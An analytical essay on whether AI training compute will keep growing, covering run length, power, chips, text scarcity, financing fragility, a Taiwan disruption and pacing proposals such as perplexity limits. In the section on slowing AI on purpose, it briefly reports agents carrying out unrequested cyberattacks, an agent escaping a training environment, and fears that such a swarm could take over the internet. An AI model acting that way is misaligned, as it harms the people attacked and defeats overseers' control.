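Longer training runs have also contributed to growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* examines 42 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest when they appeared. Their training compute grew 4.8-fold a year. To remove the effect of longer runs, Epoch AI took the 19 models with known durations and calculated how much compute the same hardware would have supplied in exactly one year. That amount grew 3.2-fold a year. Longer runs therefore multiplied growth by about 1.5 a year, which is a quarter of the total on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI puts the share at a third, but it also estimates directly that duration grew 1.4-fold a year, which would make the share a fifth. Some difference is to be expected because Epoch AI fitted the 4.8-fold and 3.2-fold trends to different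 sets of models.

Developers have good reason not to train a model for several years. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a run that starts later can overtake one that started earlier. Suppose that a run has to use the chips and methods available when it begins, and that the amount of useful work a new run can do per day grows by a factor of g each year. Waiting another month then improves the run but leaves less time before the deadline. The two effects balance when the length of the run in years is

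1 ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective a year and nothing else changes, the best length is three years. If budgets also grow 2.4-fold a year, it is 10 months. With algorithms that become six times more efficient each year, it falls to four months. Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario gives a limit of six months, but it uses one year in its main calculation because real developers might go further.

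On current trends, the largest training runs would last a year by March 2029. That date is very uncertain, as Epoch AI gives two very different 90 percent intervals for it, one from February 2028 to November 2030 and the other from 2026 to 2036. If developers accepted runs of up to three years, runs would reach that limit in 2031. In either case, once runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year unless developers added hardware faster. This slowdown would probably take several years, since some developers will stop lengthening their runs before others.

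The formula also implies that longer training runs would partly offset a slowdown elsewhere. If budgets stopped growing, the best length in the last example would rise from four months to nearly six, because developers would lose less by committing to today's hardware. The extra training time could make up for some of the chips they would otherwise have added.

The length of training runs does not seem to have limited Anthropic's models in 2026. At the end of 2025, its largest site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capacity of about 470,000 H100-equivalents. At a third of top speed, the site could perform 10^26 operations in less than four days, and most Claude models in 2026 required fewer operations than that. Anthropic presumably used fewer chips for longer, but it could have trained far larger models in much less than a year.

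### Power, chips and communication delays

In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether it would be physically possible for training compute to keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then, which is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. It estimated separately how large a run each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
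|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Communication delays matter because chips can't do all the work of training at the same time. They process batches of examples one after another, and within each batch, each layer of the network needs the previous layer's output. In very large runs, passing results between chips takes at least about 300 to 400 microseconds per layer, which adds up over millions of batches. Larger batches reduce the number of delays, but beyond a certain size they hardly improve the model. This constraint is still distant, and Epoch AI expected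 power to run short first, followed by chips.

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise numbers to double their speed, and the run to last three times as long:

27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

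If runs don't get longer, the same training run needs about 17 gigawatts, so a developer that can't lengthen its runs will reach the power limit sooner.

The power supply has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI deliberately used cautious forecasts from electricity companies and analysts, and expected the capacity of American AI data centers to grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030, or 47 percent a year. OpenAI's own capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, when it reached 1.9 gigawatts. Some outside forecasts gave OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which together would be more than a third of the 2030 figure, although not all of it is in the United States. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle site reached about 1.1 gigawatts in 2026, already the bottom of the range expected for a single site in 2030. Energy efficiency is also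 slightly ahead of the forecast. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years on 9.5 times as much electricity, so efficiency improved about 1.34-fold a year, compared with the 1.28-fold Epoch AI had expected.

Power could still become a problem for the next increase in scale. New transmission lines in the United States take about ten years, and projects have recently waited five years for a connection to the grid. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, so they can avoid some of the delay by building their own supply. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 power would add about 40 percent to the cost of the chips. That would make training more expensive but not impossible, at least below about 100 gigawatts.

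In 2024, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited how many AI chips could be made. The memory sits in stacks next to the processor, and the packaging joins the two. Manufacturers had already sold nearly all the memory they would produce until 2026. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60 percent a year, and Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year.

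Sales since then suggest growth in the upper half of that range. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If each new chip is 44 percent faster than the previous year's, as Epoch AI assumed, the number of chips has grown by about 74 percent a year. Suppliers of memory and packaging must have roughly kept up, since every AI chip needs both. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by 65 percent in one quarter, to about 800,000.

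Chips may still be in short supply. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that even record capital expenditure was not buying enough computing power to meet demand, partly because some of the money went to leases, power contracts and maintenance. Shortages of memory and packaging may well be part of why capacity isn't growing faster, but sales figures can't separate their effect from that of a lack of finished buildings or electricity.

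A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, so the total supply would have to be about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold 20 million by the end of 2025. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027, about three years before the date in the forecast.

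Even this growth depends partly on AI chips taking a rising share of the world's most advanced chip production. They used only a small part of it in 2024, so manufacturers could make more of them without building many new factories. A commenter on the essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that AI chips used 5 to 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced production in 2025. If the number of AI chips grows 74 percent a year and total production grows 20 percent, the fastest rate Epoch AI considered, a share of 10 percent in 2025 would reach nearly half by 2029. Makers of phones and laptops would then have to give up much of their supply, or growth would have to wait for new factories, which have lead times of four to five years. Another commenter expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028. Larger chips would make capacity run short sooner, because fewer of them fit on each silicon wafer.

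Developers have used less of this capacity for single runs than the 2024 study considered possible. At fourfold annual growth, the largest run should have reached about 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, twice the estimate for Grok 4. If no run has been larger than Grok 4's, training compute will have to grow 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. Physical supply probably allows that, but it would also require developers to choose runs that large.

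### Nesov's projection and the shortage of text

Nesov's projections for 2026 to 2031 combine several of these limits. They cover pretraining, the initial training on text. Nesov assumes that each run lasts three months, with chips working at 40 percent of their top speed. Nesov estimates how much power a leading developer will have, assigns roughly a quarter to a third of it to the largest run in most later years, and calculates how much compute the chips of the time would supply with that power.

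| Year of model | Power used for pretraining | Pretraining compute | Text wanted, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 gigawatts | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 160 trillion |
| 2027 | 1 gigawatt | 6 × 10^27 FLOP | 350 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 900 trillion |
| 2029 | 5 gigawatts | 8 × 10^28 FLOP | 1,800 trillion |
| 2030 | 7 gigawatts | 10^29 FLOP | 2,000 trillion |
| 2031 | 11 gigawatts | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 3,000 trillion |

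Compute grows about 15-fold from 2026 to 2028 (3.9-fold a year), but only 11-fold from 2028 to 2031 (2.2-fold a year). Nearly all of the slowdown comes from slower growth in the power supply. The power used for pretraining rises tenfold in the first two years and less than fourfold in the next three, while chips keep improving.

Text becomes scarce over the same period. Nesov assumes that developers have up to 200 trillion tokens of unique text, which is enough for the 2026 model but only a fifteenth of what the 2031 model would ideally use. A larger model needs more text to make good use of its size. If a model and its training data each grow tenfold, training takes a hundred times as much compute, so the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of compute.

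Part of the shortage comes from sparser models, which Nesov expects developers to adopt. These models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. They get better results from the same compute but need more text for each parameter they use. The 2028 model would need 900 trillion tokens because it uses one parameter in 30. If it used one in eight, as Nesov assumes for 2026, it would need about 630 trillion.

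Developers can also train on the same text more than once. *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov's 2025 essay, cites experiments in which repeating text up to about five times worked almost as well as using new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. In his newer projection, developers make up for the missing text partly with repetition and partly with larger models, so even the 2031 model is trained on the same text only about four times. That is within the range that worked well, but the experiments used less than a trillion tokens. A commenter objected that a much larger collection may already contain the same ideas in many different words, in which case repeating it would help less.

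Developers can still run chips when text is scarce, but each additional operation becomes less valuable, which weakens the case for paying for the next training run. A shortage could even increase the compute developers use if they had models write new training text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that producing good enough text this way might take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the total. Developers now also use compute for reinforcement learning, which depends less on new text than on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

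The amounts in Nesov's projection are probably too high. In 2025 he expected that a data center finished in 2026 could train a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The newer projection put the 2026 models at a third of that, and after Anthropic's disclosure he cut his 2027 figure to a quarter of the one in the table. The projected slowdown after 2028 is more credible than the amounts, because it depends on how fast capacity grows rather than on how much of it Anthropic used in 2026.

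This slowdown is also much gentler than the one in Nesov's 2025 essay, which had compute growing 3.55-fold a year until 2028 and then only 1.4-fold a year, because funding would stop growing and only better chips would still add compute. Compute would then increase 2.7-fold from 2028 to 2031 instead of 11-fold. A commenter who worked from chip production instead of budgets expected long-run growth of 1.56-fold a year, since factories would keep expanding by about 30 percent a year. Nesov doubted that expanding production would help individual training systems grow if their cost was the limit. The commenter also expected chip makers' profit margins to fall once demand growth slowed, but Nesov calculated that eliminating those margins would save less than three of the 22 years he thought it would take to repeat the growth of 2022 to 2028.

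### Whether growth is already slowing

Growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. There is some sign of further slowing since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may be a pause between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

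A modest slowdown would be hard to detect in these data. If annual growth fell from 2.5-fold to twofold, quarterly growth would fall from 26 percent to 19 percent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two, and that some figures are averages spread over several quarters because companies report on different calendars. Establishing a new trend would take more than a quarter or two of slower sales.

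Growth in total capacity appears to have slowed more, from threefold in 2025 to 2.6-fold in the latest estimate. This is mostly a delayed effect of the earlier change in sales growth. About 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add 33 million and the total will rise 2.7-fold, to 53 million. Total capacity would therefore grow more slowly even if sales kept growing at the same rate. The same lag explains why Epoch AI could report that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 without contradicting the lower figure for new chips.

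Counting operations also misses some of the progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its computing power. Agents work with long texts, and chips often spend more time moving stored data than calculating with it. The capacity to run agents can therefore grow quickly even when growth in arithmetic capacity slows, though this does little to increase the size of training runs.

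Growth in the capacity of the largest data center had not slowed by mid-2026. Capacity was still doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, although the rate could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold because the estimate is based on ten record-setting stages of construction. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027, and Hyperion to have 3.7 million at the beginning of 2028. Growth between those two sites would be only 2.2-fold a year, leaving Hyperion about 30 percent below the trend line, although Epoch AI describes this as a return to the trend.

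Construction is continuing despite the gap. Epoch AI expected three other sites to have about a million H100-equivalents each by the end of 2026: Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. A developer can connect data centers for a single training run, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. A pause in the growth of the largest site would therefore limit training only if connecting sites this large proved impractical.

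Spending by the leading developers has slowed least. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure grew about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's is growing threefold a year. Some of this increase went to higher rents and expensive short contracts rather than more chips. The rest is possible because the two companies are still a limited part of the market, so their spending can grow faster than the market does. The firms that build most of the data centers have been raising their capital expenditure by only 70 to 84 percent a year.

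OpenAI's plans allow for somewhat slower growth. It forecast data center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold a year in the two years before. If energy efficiency keeps improving at its recent rate, OpenAI's computing power would grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of fourfold.

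## How growth could stop suddenly

AI computing capacity would stop growing within months if a war or blockade cut off Taiwan's chip factories. A financial crash would take longer to stop growth. Even if companies halved their spending overnight, capacity would still grow by about 40 percent over the following year, because the remaining budget would still buy many chips. Governments or developers could stop a record training run in a day, but most measures AI companies proposed in late 2026 would limit what models can do or when companies may use and release them, without shutting down the chips.

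### Capacity after spending stops growing

Suppose that installed capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year and now stands at 1. A year ago it was 0.4, so companies added the other 0.6, or 60 percent of the total, in the last twelve months. If they spend the same amount again and each dollar buys 30 percent more computing, they add

0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78

and capacity grows 1.78-fold in a year when spending did not grow at all. The table continues the calculation for three years.

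| Spending on chips | First year | Second year | Third year | Capacity after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises fast enough to continue the trend | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 15.6 |
| Stays flat | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 4.1 |
| Halves at once, then stays flat | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.6 |
| No chips available at any price | None | None | None | 1.0 |

These figures do not account for hardware retirements. Retirements make little difference at first, because after years of 2.5-fold annual growth only about 3 percent of capacity is more than four years old. They would matter more later, when the very large amount of hardware bought in 2025 and 2026 wears out.

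The size of the largest training run doesn't have to rise and fall with total computing capacity. If a crash ruined some developers, the survivors could rent the ruined developers' chips cheaply and train larger models than before, provided they still saw a reason to. Most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs were small for reasons other than a lack of chips.

### How a loss of confidence becomes canceled orders

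When a company borrows to buy chips instead of using its profits, its lenders can also influence when it stops buying. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, and equal to almost 40 percent of the $795 billion that the five largest spenders plan to invest.

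Storm cites a 2025 projection by JP Morgan that data centers would need about $700 billion in 2026, which companies could probably raise from their own cash and ordinary bonds. By 2030, data centers would need over $1.4 trillion a year, more than those sources could then supply. Spending is ahead of that schedule. If the five companies invest $1,090 billion in 2027 and 44 percent more in 2028, they will pass $1.4 trillion that year. The two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same projects, but companies could start looking for other lenders two years earlier than the bank expected.

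Some of the borrowing depends on AI developers' promises to rent the new capacity for years. The $895 billion of commitments that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 would average $89.5 billion a year over ten years. If all of that went to computing, and computing continued to take 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $154 billion a year, 2.3 times its present rate. That seems achievable for a company whose revenue rose 12-fold in a year. But Anthropic would still owe the money if growth stopped, and the $81.3 billion it raised in its stock market listing would cover less than one year of these payments.

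Commitments can delay a stop as well as cause one. A developer that has signed a contract has to keep paying even after it becomes less optimistic, which keeps construction going. Construction stops abruptly when the developer can no longer pay. OpenAI is closer to that point than Anthropic, because it spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Without cash in reserve or new money from investors, it would have to cut its costs by 52 percent to match its revenue. If revenue kept growing almost 50 percent a quarter, it would cover today's costs after two more quarters, but so far OpenAI's costs have risen too.

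Suppliers that are also investors make these risks harder to separate. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) cites a review of 14 "circular" deals since 2023. Companies provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for commitments of $1.4 trillion in future revenue, or 68 cents of financing for each dollar of promised sales. In one deal that Storm describes, the chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy 10 percent of AMD for a penny a share. OpenAI could sell the shares to help pay for chips, but they would be worth least when the industry was in trouble and OpenAI most needed the money.

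Suppose investors refuse OpenAI's next request for funds. OpenAI asks its cloud providers, including Oracle, to postpone the capacity it has agreed to rent. Oracle's expansion depends heavily on OpenAI, so its lenders see that it may lose income they were counting on and charge it higher interest. Oracle then cancels orders for chips it has not yet received. Nvidia's sales and share price fall, so it has less to invest in its own customers, and the next developer finds it harder to raise money. Although each company acts sensibly, one failed funding round leads to a general fall in orders.

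The trigger could also come from outside the industry. Vamvakidis and Wu, who write for the International Monetary Fund, warn that rising yields on government bonds could lower the value of AI companies. Higher interest rates would hurt the data centers' own finances less, because chips have short lives. If investors want a return of 15 percent a year instead of 10, an asset that lasts five years has to earn 13 percent more, while one that lasts twenty years has to earn 36 percent more. Higher rates are therefore more likely to stop the expansion by frightening lenders and shareholders than by making chips unprofitable.

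Vamvakidis and Wu rank an AI-driven market correction among three main risks to financial markets, but they describe a scenario, not a forecast. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, gave a similar warning in November 2026. He said financial stability could be at risk if markets overvalue the returns on AI, if profits arrive late or if the public loses trust in the technology, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). These warnings are good evidence that a crash would spread but much weaker evidence of how likely one is, since central banks have a duty to warn of dangers that may never occur.

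### The telecommunications bust

American telecommunications companies went through all of this after 2000. In the late 1990s they laid fiber across the country because they believed internet traffic was doubling every few months, and they borrowed heavily to pay for it. Equipment makers lent them money to buy equipment. Lucent, then the largest American maker, had promised to lend customers about $8 billion, including up to $2 billion for Winstar, a young company. In 2001 Lucent refused to lend Winstar more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy that April. WorldCom, a much larger company, filed in July 2002.

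Telecommunications companies invested nearly $120 billion in 2000 and less than $60 billion in 2003, according to their trade association, USTelecom. Most of the drop came in 2002, two years after technology shares peaked. Equipment makers suffered more. Lucent's revenue fell from $21 billion in its 2001 financial year to $8.5 billion two years later. Two decades after the peak, telecommunications companies were still investing less than in 2000, even without adjusting for inflation.

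Halving over three years means falling by about 21 percent a year. If spending on AI chips fell that fast, a 30 percent yearly improvement in chips would slightly more than make up for it:

0.79 × 1.3 ≈ 1.03

Companies would then add about as much capacity each year as they did in the last year of the boom. Total capacity would grow 1.6-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. So even a bust as deep as the one in telecommunications would slow the growth of AI capacity without stopping it.

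One reason to expect a different outcome is that chips age much faster than fiber. In Arab News' *The AI bubble's shaky math*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey points out that the fiber of the 1990s still carries traffic, because companies could upgrade the electronics at each end and keep the cable. AI companies have to replace their chips every few years, so investors who buy too many will lose more of their money than those who laid too much fiber. But the surplus would also disappear sooner. Unused fiber discouraged new construction for many years, whereas surplus chips would be out of date in perhaps three to five years. Anyone who still wanted to train a leading model would then have to buy new ones.

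Frey also contrasts how the two booms were financed. The downturn of the early 2000s mostly hurt shareholders, and its effects were fairly short-lived. Frey makes an exception for telecommunications, where debt played a larger part. AI companies increasingly rely on bonds, leases and private loans that are ultimately tied to banks and insurers, so he expects trouble to appear first in credit markets. He is therefore arguing that AI is becoming more like telecommunications, the worst-hit industry of that time.

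The strongest contrast is that profitable companies do much of the buying. In the third quarter of 2026, the five largest spenders were investing roughly as much as their operations brought in. If lenders withdrew completely, these companies could in principle keep spending near the 2026 level from their own income, and capacity would grow as in the table's row for flat spending. Cutting the full $305 billion would reduce their spending by 38 percent, and capacity would still grow almost 1.5-fold in the first year. Their spending would halve only if their managers also lost confidence or their other businesses declined. Spending by Oracle and the smaller data center owners could fall much further because they have less income of their own.

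### Losing Taiwan's chip factories

TSMC, the main manufacturer of AI chips, has most of its factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association reported that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. They estimated that replacing all of Taiwan's contract chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. Epoch AI gives a lead time of four to five years for a new advanced factory, so three years would probably be optimistic, especially with every country ordering the same machines at once.

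AI chips might recover sooner than the rest of the industry. They use only a small share of the most advanced production capacity, so factories in South Korea and the United States could in theory replace much of the lost supply by making AI chips instead of phone and laptop chips. But engineers design a chip for one manufacturer's process, and moving it to another usually takes a year or more. TSMC's factory in Arizona uses TSMC's own processes and began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025, but at first it had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. The supply of AI chips would probably fall close to zero for a year or so and then recover slowly.

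A blockade could stop chip production without damaging the factories, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' worth of natural gas, which supplies a large part of its electricity. Finished chips are light enough to leave by plane, so a partial blockade that let planes through would do less harm, at least until fuel or chemicals ran short. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would reduce world output by about 5 percent in the first year and a war by about 10 percent, or $10 trillion. In a war, AI companies would therefore lose many of their customers as well as their chip supply.

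If chip shipments stopped, capacity would still grow for a few months as chips already sold were installed. If shipments had stopped at the end of 2025, these installations would have raised capacity by 25 to 67 percent over the following three to six months, and growth would then have ended. One year without new chips would leave capacity at 40 percent of what it would have been with 2.5-fold annual growth, and three years would leave it at 6 percent. Developers could keep enlarging their biggest training runs for a while by taking chips from other uses, but chip rents would rise steeply and owners would keep old chips running as long as they could.

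Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely this is. A risk of 1 percent a year would add up to about 5 percent over five years, and a risk of 5 percent a year would add up to about 23 percent. Ordinary accidents are much less serious. TSMC had most of its machines running again within a day of the April 2024 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years.

### Slowing AI development on purpose

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments. But he added that pacing "does not mean halting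 model training", and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

The second essay proposes a law that would go further than Anthropic's own steps. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training, and companies could not train or deploy models above set capability thresholds without matching safeguards (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of that wait, paused general releases of new frontier models, and postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January.

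The postponement is the only one of Anthropic's steps that directly affects a large training run, and it lasts about six weeks. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a six-week delay makes them about 17 percent smaller on any given date. The postponement applies only to pretraining, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), so the rest of the company's research can continue. Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, and Anthropic could extend the delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not see a short delay as a reason to sell, though one morning of trading is weak evidence.

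OpenAI proposed a different limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist recommended perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, one takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

perplexity = e^(−average of the logarithms)

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to provide proof of safeguards before passing a threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits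 on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought perplexity had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining, so a limit based on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's data. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), but they scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

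In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much such a limit would slow progress. Among open reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as at the open frontier (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). If the result also applies to the leading closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

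A limit on perplexity could make pretraining runs shrink rather than just stop growing. If algorithms keep getting six times more efficient each year, a run at the limit would need only a sixth as much compute as the year before. Developers could still use the spare chips for reinforcement learning or to serve customers, so total training compute might keep rising while pretraining shrank. Under a limit on compute, better algorithms would keep producing more capable models from the same number of operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher who, for that reason, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a limit than compute alone.

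| Measure | What it limits directly | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model for capability research | None |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Release | None, unless lost sales reduce its budget |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Start of one training run | Delays that run by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI's perplexity limit | Capability after pretraining | Limits pretraining runs but leaves reinforcement learning free |
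| Thresholds in Amodei's proposed law | Training or deployment | Could stop a run but would leave the chips in place |
| Ban on new data centers | Construction | Limits the growth of capacity |

Limits of this kind also leave companies with unused algorithms or chips that they can quickly put to use later, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Under a perplexity limit, companies would keep discovering better algorithms and could use them all at once if someone lifted or broke the limit. A pause in training would leave a similar overhang of chips. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year through a one-year pause, the first training run afterwards could be as large as it would have been without the pause. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could manipulate the measure. For example, a model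 that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. They still support a perplexity limit because the time gained could outweigh the faster progress later.

Short stops are possible. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment. A long stop would need most leading developers to take part, and Amodei thinks some forms of coordination between them would need government support. Several heads of AI companies endorsed his first essay within hours, according to Parekh, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and the US government called the idea a hoax.

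Political opinion could change quickly after a disaster. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Governments might then order a real halt to training, whatever they thought of voluntary limits. Developers would still owe rent, and Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments would not shrink even if it stopped training. A long halt could therefore set off the same chain of canceled orders as the failed funding round in the earlier example.

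### Restrictions on building data centers

Governments can also limit compute by refusing to let companies build data centers. Singapore largely stopped approving new ones from 2019 to 2022, and many projects moved across the border to Malaysia. In the United States, the research group Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Much of that total was delayed rather than blocked, and developers could often choose another town. Local restrictions are therefore more likely to delay data centers than to end growth.

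In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centers. If a moratorium covered the whole country and companies could not move abroad, they would be limited to the power and buildings they already had. They could still replace old chips with more efficient ones. OpenAI's computing power per unit of electricity has improved about 1.34-fold a year, so companies' computing power could grow at about that rate in the long run. If the moratorium spared sites already under construction, growth would stay faster than that for another year or two.

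The federal government has had strong reasons to avoid such a ban. Storm reports that in 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession. That argument gets stronger as AI spending takes a larger share of the economy, but a government that considers AI more dangerous than a recession could still impose a ban.
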